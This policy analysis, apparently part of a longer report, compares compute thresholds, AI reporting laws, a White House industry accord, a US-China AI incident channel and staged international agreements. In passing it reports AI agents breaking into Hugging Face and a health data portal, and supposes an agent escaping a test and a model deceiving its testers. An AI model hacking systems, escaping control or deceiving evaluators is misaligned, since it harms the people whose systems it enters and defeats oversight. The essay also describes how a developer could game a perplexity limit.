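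Poorer countries accepted the cuts because the Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, pays their extra costs of compliance, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, almost half of it carried over from earlier contributions, although the protocol's technical experts had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. If the shortfall lasts, developing countries will have less reason to accept faster cuts.

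The chemical convention had no comparable fund, although the United States, Germany and others helped Russia pay to destroy its stockpile. Most armies had little need for chemical weapons, which are awkward to use and less effective against protected troops. Large chemical companies wanted to distance themselves from these weapons and helped negotiators test inspection methods before 1993. They also had a commercial interest in their countries joining, because the convention restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with non-members.

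Both treaties confine the easier procedures to narrow subjects. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, excludes the rules on challenge inspections from its simplified procedure. Governments were willing to be outvoted on which chemicals to control and how quickly, but kept much tighter control over who could enter their territory. The European Union's AI law gives the European Commission a similarly narrow power to update the compute threshold without full parliamentary approval, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

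## National AI reporting laws and the power to change their thresholds

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report on their largest models, and the American federal government had a similar rule for almost fifteen months. These are partial regimes whose parties are companies. A company can stay out only by giving up the market, whereas a state can simply decline a treaty. But the lawmakers who set up such a regime can repeal it without foreign consent.

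All four rules select models mainly by training compute, so whoever sets the compute threshold can widen or narrow the regime.

| Rule | Training compute above which duties apply | Who can change the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, for the strictest duties | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | In force, with fines possible since August |
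| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | State legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Every provider has to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers.

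Under the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the Act, developers are expected to know whether a model will pass the threshold before it is finished. In a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that the duty to notify should start when a developer commits resources to the main training run (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). They also asked for clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be of passing the threshold.

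The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the model keeps its classification if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The threshold therefore mostly determines which companies have to come forward themselves, since the Commission has to notice a model below it before designating it.

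### Who can move the European threshold

Article 51 tells the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does so by a delegated act, a rule that the Commission makes itself because legislators have lent it the power to adjust non-essential parts of a law. Article 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* prints as amended, sets out the procedure:

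1. The Commission consults experts chosen by the member states.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit.
3. Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend this to six.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold binds every provider in the EU.

To object, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members and the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes well over half of the governments. A single government therefore can't block a change. Opponents have to find a majority, whereas under the ozone treaty supporters of a tighter limit may need a two-thirds majority. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the whole power at any time. If neither does, the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the extension.

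Few earlier arms control treaties had an expansion clause this easy to use. But only the Commission can start the procedure, and it has been slow to do so. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official text of 27 July 2026 still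 set the threshold at 10²⁵.

Part of the difficulty is that people who call the threshold outdated don't agree on whether it is too low or too high.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, put a rate on the improvement in algorithms that erodes a fixed threshold. They estimated that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their range of uncertainty ran from 5 to 14 months. If h is the halving time in months, then

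compute needed after t months = original compute × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a model needed 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force. Two years later, the compute required has halved three times, so a developer can match the model with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure is about 3 × 10²⁴ at the slowest rate in the range and about 3.6 × 10²³ at the fastest. All three are well under the threshold.

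On the chips assumed earlier (10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% use), the original run takes 10,000 chips about 29 days, and the later run takes 1,000 chips about 36 days. Many more companies can afford the later run, and none of them would have to notify the Commission, even though their models could do the same things that made the 2024 model look risky. The estimate is rough because it averages over a decade of research. It also measures how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help someone build a weapon.

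At the same time, the leading developers have been using more compute for each new generation of models, so a growing number of models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP without being close to the most capable. The threshold has to fall if the law is meant to cover every model with the abilities that worried legislators in 2023, but rise if it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models.

The Act gives some support to both readings. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, which favours the French and German position. But Article 51 also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for updating the threshold, which alone are a reason to lower it. The better reading probably depends on the danger. Newer models help defenders find and fix software flaws, so a model that alarmed security experts in 2024 may worry them much less in 2026. This argument is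 harder to make about biological weapons, because vaccines and hospitals improve more slowly than AI.

Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the threshold, with continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups. This would at least keep the threshold from becoming outdated through neglect, though someone would still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. The Commission can also designate individual models, which partly addresses those that fall below the threshold. This power works best for well-known products and worst for models that small companies train cheaply and hardly advertise.

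### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models had duties for a year before the Commission gained the power, on 2 August 2026, to punish them for ignoring these. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes escalating measures. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, order the provider to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Ignoring a request or giving misleading answers can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

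The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

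One of the events behind such questions happened in July, just before the powers began, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a European association of small technology firms that called the EU's response "silence". But the Commission could not yet open a formal investigation, and the later requests suggest that it was willing to use its new powers once it had them.

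Staffing may limit oversight more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. If tens of additional models pass 10²⁵ FLOP, each will get less attention. This is the most practical argument for raising the threshold, but hiring more evaluators would solve the problem equally well.

Many providers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The original Act let the Commission give the code general validity throughout the EU, which could have made it close to a common rule.

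The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first substantial amendment to the Act, removed that option on the grounds that a code with limited legal effect did not need formal approval. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It changed the regime's scope in several other ways, widening it in some and narrowing it in others.

The amendment's largest change was to delay the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or banks use to assess borrowers. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the amendment moved the start to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators delayed the rules because technical standards were late and many national authorities did not exist yet. A timetable in domestic law is evidently easy to postpone.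 Unlike opponents of the chemical weapons treaty's factory inspections, the EU's legislators only had to pass another law by their normal procedure.

The duties for general-purpose models started on time, and the AI Office gained power over some of the products built on them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists powers to carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose repeated penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The powers cover AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If a company runs a chatbot on its own model, officials can inspect its premises and interview its staff about the chatbot, but they have to rely on document requests and technical evaluations for the model itself.

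### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies, and the president needs authority from an existing law to use one to impose duties on companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

Companies that were using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a finished model). The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

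A cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That speed takes about 100,000 of the chips in the example above. Busy 40% of the time, a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting a model, in about 29 days. Reporting both clusters and models gave the government two chances to notice a large project. The figures for a cluster are easier to check than those for a model because the building and its power supply are hard to hide.

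All these numbers were provisional. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions after consulting other departments and to update them regularly. No legislature had to approve an update and no other body could formally object, so this was the easiest of the four rules to expand. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports and a higher network speed threshold for clusters, but it had not finished the regulation when the administration ended.

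President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Critics had argued that the Defense Production Act, a law about wartime supplies, was a poor basis for supervising software, and no court had settled the question. The Act remained in force, so a later president could try to use it to restore the duty. But companies had little reason to build their procedures around a rule that might not outlast the next election. Congress could have made the duty durable by passing a law, but negotiations would have been much slower and more uncertain.

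### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

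Companies with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise find very hard to learn about. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may well reveal more than the threat of fines does.

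Under California's SB 53, only the legislature can change who is covered. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but it cannot adopt them. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold by regulation. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept a compute threshold despite this objection, but dropped the agency's power to revise it.

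New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The office can write rules, so what reports must contain may expand without a new law. It is much less clear that the office could change the two thresholds, because they are part of the statute.

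By the same arithmetic, a model that took 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ at the start of 2028. A start-up could then match it without reporting anything in either state, though it would have to notify the Commission if it offered the model in Europe. The revenue test leaves a second gap, because a well-funded laboratory with few sales can exceed the compute threshold and still avoid the duty to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. Legislators chose that test to protect small firms, and when only a few rich companies could afford a frontier model, revenue was a fair way to identify them.

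### The federal attempt to override the states

AI companies and the Trump administration have argued that fifty different state laws would burden developers and slow the country's progress. California's and New York's laws are so similar that they are weak evidence of such a burden, although other states may write quite different ones. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order alone cannot cancel a state law.

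Only Congress or the courts can do that. The White House's National Policy Framework (2026) asked Congress to override state laws that the White House considered too burdensome, but Congress had not enacted the framework by 1 July. In August IFP, a Washington think tank, was still urging Congress to legislate on incident reports, whistleblower protection and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. It also asked for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. A federal law along these lines could extend reporting nationwide, while one that only overrode state laws would end existing reporting.

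### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of checks on frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems;
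- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The passage on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

The outside audit goes beyond California's SB 53, which lets companies describe their use of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. But each company can pick its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so two companies could pass audits that examined very different things. The findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to send them to the government or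 publish them. In arms control terms, this is closer to an internal inspection than to a declaration that others can check.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of self-policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also reported that the companies were to police themselves. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* gives the criticism of a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The former official objects that the accord's signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, where a government lawyer would have insisted on "shall". The accord does not compel the companies to act or change their commercial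 reasons for pressing ahead.

The wording is slightly firmer than this suggests. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a statement that each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. A public promise can matter because customers, investors and journalists can ask whether a company has hired its auditor. But they would have trouble judging the audit itself, and no official is responsible for judging it.

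The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, and according to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress and the states can quote that sentence when they draft a bill. It does not specify who would decide whether to codify the steps, when they would decide, or what evidence would be enough, so the accord has no expansion clause.

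## AI monitoring between governments: the US-China incident channel and proposals for staged agreements

Four days before Trump and the six companies signed the White House accord, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. Each government described it in a single sentence. Researchers have been asking what the channel could grow into, and whether governments should start with something much stricter.

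### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dates the last round of official US-China talks on AI to May 2024, under President Biden. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury took charge on the American side. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, describes the talks planned for September as the first of Trump's second term to deal only with AI.

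On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese negotiators in New York that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication rather than a treaty. The US trade representative said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, which China has most consistently wanted to reopen.

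Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government announced afterwards. The White House, using Trump's preferred name for AI, described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet by November and discuss risks and benefits. The two countries would also "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used nearly the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

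The published wording is looser than Bessent's proposal, which called for notification of incidents above a certain level of seriousness. The announcements promise a channel, but they set no such level and don't commit either government to using the channel.

Bessent gave a little more detail in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the channel would let the governments alert each other directly to serious incidents, and they also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. But when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the official Chinese account did not mention the channel. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under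 human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

The agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions rests on what Bessent told a television interviewer the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it in a written statement. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would extend that agreement to other military operations. It is unclear how far it would go, including whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

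Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "pact" on common AI standards in Manchester next November. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on reporting by Politico, says Burnham will need both American and Chinese support and will probably begin with private talks rather than an announcement in Miami.

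### What the channel leaves undefined

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The company has to notice and tell the US government. An official then has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report, find the right person in Beijing and choose what to reveal. Neither government has published rules for any of these steps.

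Similar incidents have already happened. Agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA.

The first gap is in domestic reporting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents before the governments could report to each other. The United States has no such federal rule. California's law requires companies to report to a state office, usually within 15 days. By then, the Chinese hospital would have found the intruder and formed its own view of what happened.

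Experts also disagree about which incidents should count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, would include malfunctions, loss of control, theft by outsiders, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and accidental cross-border effects. It would use other channels for attacks that one state attributes to the other.

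That exclusion would help keep accusations out of a technical exchange, but officials can't apply it in the first few hours of an incident. When a foreign AI agent appears in a hospital's network, nobody there knows whether it was sent on purpose. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who doubts that either government could currently assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. A useful channel would therefore have to accept calls about incidents whose cause is unknown and let officials move them elsewhere later.

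Neither government has said who will staff the channel. In the earlier round of talks, the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, while China's science ministry, planning commission, and internet and industry regulators supported its delegation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The US Treasury has led this time, but it doesn't test AI models. Triolo thinks the channel will need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from the two countries' existing AI safety bodies.

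The hardest question may be how much to disclose. Admitting that an agent has escaped is only mildly embarrassing, but a warning that helps the other side stop the agent would have to describe how it behaves and which weaknesses it exploits. A rival's intelligence service would want to know both. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects such information.

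A line is also of no use if one side won't answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore advises the two governments to make a habit of talking. The provisional recommendations likewise call for regular exchanges when there is no emergency.

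### From the 1963 hotline to the risk reduction centres

The United States and the Soviet Union started with a channel just as limited. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, long messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963, while deadlocked over inspections of suspected nuclear tests, the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, which opened that August. It carried written text, which gave each side time to translate carefully, and neither government was required to use it.

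| Step | What it added |
|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct link between the leaders |
| Agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | A duty to report specified incidents and some missile launches |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1988 | A permanently staffed office in each capital for routine notices |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF), 1988 | Missile data and notices of inspections, sent through the centres |
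| Strategic arms treaty (START), in force 1994 | Detailed data on long-range weapons, sent through the centres |

The 1971 agreement is the most useful model for an AI channel because it defined what each side had to report. Each side had to notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Because this included unexplained incidents, a government had to call before it knew what had happened. Each side also had to tell the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. Finally, each had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

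The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in September 1987 and opened them on 1 April 1988. At first the centres mainly passed on notices of missile launches. The agreement let the two sides change the list of notices by mutual consent "as relevant new agreements are reached", and required the centres' staff to meet at least once a year. Two months after the opening, the INF treaty came into force, and the centres began to carry the treaty's data and inspection notices. START later added a far larger volume of messages.

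The US-Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres are a good example of a channel that grew, but they did not cause the growth. Negotiators had nearly finished the INF treaty when the two governments agreed on the centres, and both agreements followed Gorbachev's change of policy. The centres saved the treaty's drafters from designing a communication system and gave officials on both sides daily practice in exchanging accurate data.

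In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the same link for serious cyber incidents, which showed that a channel built for messages about missiles could be adapted without a new treaty. The American government used the link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in that year's election. The warning came after months of Russian hacking, so it also shows how little a channel can do about deliberate hostile acts.

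The AI case is harder to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union could each check a launch notice against their own radar and satellites, but a government told that a rogue agent has been shut down may have no independent way to confirm it. The US-China channel is also still at the hotline stage. It took the United States and the Soviet Union eight years to get from their hotline to a list of reportable incidents, and another 17 to reach the first inspections under the INF treaty.

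### Proposals that begin with monitoring

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes starting with regular meetings of government technical experts, who would share research and plans for assessing the risks of AI models. Neither side would have to trade anything for what it learned. The experts might eventually discuss red lines and restrictions on releasing models, but only after these exchanges had restored some trust. Arguments over export controls would stay in separate talks. The proposal resembles the early European confidence-building measures and shares their weakness of having no mechanism to move the parties to the next stage.

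The researcher Mark Daley's "reference case" goes further. Governments would declare training runs above a compute threshold and accept monitoring of them, but no rule would cap their size. This would give monitors an "opening inventory", a term from nuclear safeguards. The proposal's main attraction is that a government could accept it without slowing its own companies. Inspectors could also check whether declarations match electricity use and chip records before anyone has a strong reason to cheat.

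Another proposal is to make a quick interim deal first and a durable one later. The interim deal would use whatever checks are available now, so that negotiators could work on the durable one without a race under way. The United States and the Soviet Union took this approach in 1972, when they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years, relying on satellites for verification, while they negotiated a fuller treaty. They signed that treaty in 1979, two years after the freeze had formally expired, and it never came into force. Both sides still broadly observed the limits for some years. An interim deal can therefore outlast its deadline, but the durable deal may not be ready when it is needed.

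Haydn Belfield, who works on AI policy, proposes an international system based on national laws. Each country would regulate its own frontier developers, for instance by requiring risk assessments, approval before large training runs and reports on how data centres use their chips. An International AI Agency would monitor these national regimes and certify those that met a common standard. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regime could not import advanced AI chips.

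Belfield's plan gives countries a reason to join, which is hard to do in most partial regimes. A country that wants chips needs a certificate, much as a country that wanted reactors in the 1960s had to accept safeguards. Inspectors would also deal mostly with regulators, so fewer foreigners would need to enter the companies' buildings. But the incentive is strongest for countries that neither make advanced chips nor have a rival supplier. It is weak for China, whose participation matters most after the United States'. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, The Straits Times reported. China could also see the certificate requirement as the existing export controls under a new name.

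### Why MIRI would begin with a ban

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would immediately ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A run on 10,000 chips would reach the banned level in less than three days. A council of member governments could change both thresholds. The draft would also restrict research that makes powerful AI easier to build. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where monitors can check how it is used.

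Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them, busy 40% of the time, would need around five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The registration rule is therefore meant to exempt only clusters too small to break the ban in any reasonable time.

The MIRI paper gives two main reasons for not starting with monitoring alone. It argues that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a system that humans can't control, and that monitors might record that run accurately and still be unable to stop it. A regime that waits for evidence of danger before setting limits assumes that the evidence will come early enough and that governments will then act on it.

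Their other reason is that delay makes limits harder to enforce. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of about 23 in three years. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would then need about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could supply in 80 days. Monitors who had counted only large data centres during those three years would then have to look for machines that fit in an ordinary room. The draft also restricts research because a ban on large training runs would become less effective if better algorithms kept making small runs more powerful.

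The second argument is stronger because it holds even for people who are unsure how dangerous advanced AI will be. Nuclear negotiators could wait for better seismometers, expecting tests to become easier to detect, but waiting may make AI agreements harder to verify. Better monitoring equipment could offset some of that difficulty.

The draft's weakness is political. It acknowledges that the agreement would impose large costs on industry and financial markets, and that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. It also proposes steps that governments could take towards the agreement now, so it accepts monitoring as preparation but objects to treating it as protection.

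One possible compromise between Daley's plan and MIRI's is for governments to agree in advance what would follow from particular findings. A 90-day training run would finish long before diplomats could negotiate a response from scratch. Even the uncontroversial agreement on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers took almost two years from the summit that launched the discussions. If states declared their runs and had already decided which test results would pause one, monitoring might lead to action in time. But agreeing on those results means having much of the argument about limits at the start, which a monitoring-only deal is supposed to avoid.

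### Limits that would move with the models

Some AI companies have begun to propose their own limits. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise in steps, and passing each step would require a demonstration of adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

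Unusually, OpenAI's proposed limits would start as a ceiling and loosen as companies proved that they could manage the risks, whereas ozone limits started loose and tightened as members gained confidence. Under a scheme like OpenAI's, delay would leave the stricter limit in place, since it would stay until somebody showed that the next one was safe.

A moving limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. For each word in a test passage, the model gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

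perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives the four correct words in a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity that no model may go below without approval.

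A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute threshold because it would not need revision as algorithms improve. It would still cover an equally good model trained with less computation.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to work with others on measurement. But Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

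A developer could game perplexity by adjusting the probabilities its model outputs. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of 90%, and the developer changes that figure to 50%. If every word in the passage were like this, perplexity would rise from about 1.1 to 2, and the model would look much weaker even though it would still choose the same words. An outside evaluator with full access to the model could probably catch such a crude trick, but that is much closer access than a reporting law provides. The evaluator would also have to use the same text for every company and correct for differences in how models divide text into pieces.

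The objection about reinforcement learning is more serious because it applies even to honest companies. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research while barely improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company at the limit would have a strong incentive to focus on such training, and perplexity would then understate the progress that worries people most. Perplexity could still be useful as one of several declared figures, alongside compute and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. It would probably fail within a generation or two of models if it were the only trigger for a limit.

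Both companies' proposals, like the White House accord, also leave open who should judge whether the safeguards are adequate. A company's competitors are poorly placed to do this, since they may want either to hold that company back or to pass the next limit themselves.

### Whether a leader would warn its rival

Some doubt that governments will reach any of these stages. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that current relations allow, VOA reported. The United States is ahead in AI and wants to stay there, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither government is keen to accept limits or explain its failures to the other.

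Trump's statements support this view. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*, and in Shenzhen he said he opposed "globalist regulation" of it. China, by contrast, wants the United Nations to have a central role, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chan, who favours the talks, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

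The leader's reluctance to share information is partly rational. A government gains from giving a warning if

p × C > D

where p is the chance that the rival will notice the incident and mistake it for an attack, C is the damage that mistake would cause, and D is the cost of what the warning reveals. If an American agent breaks into a Chinese power company, p and C are both high. D is fairly low, because Chinese engineers will find much of the evidence anyway. The United States should want to call first.

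The United States would have less reason to report a new model that deceives its testers inside an American laboratory. China doesn't know about the incident and so can't misread it, while a report would reveal what the model can do and where the company's controls failed. Governments would therefore tend to use a voluntary channel to report accidents that cross borders but not near-accidents inside companies, from which other developers would learn the most about what could go wrong next.

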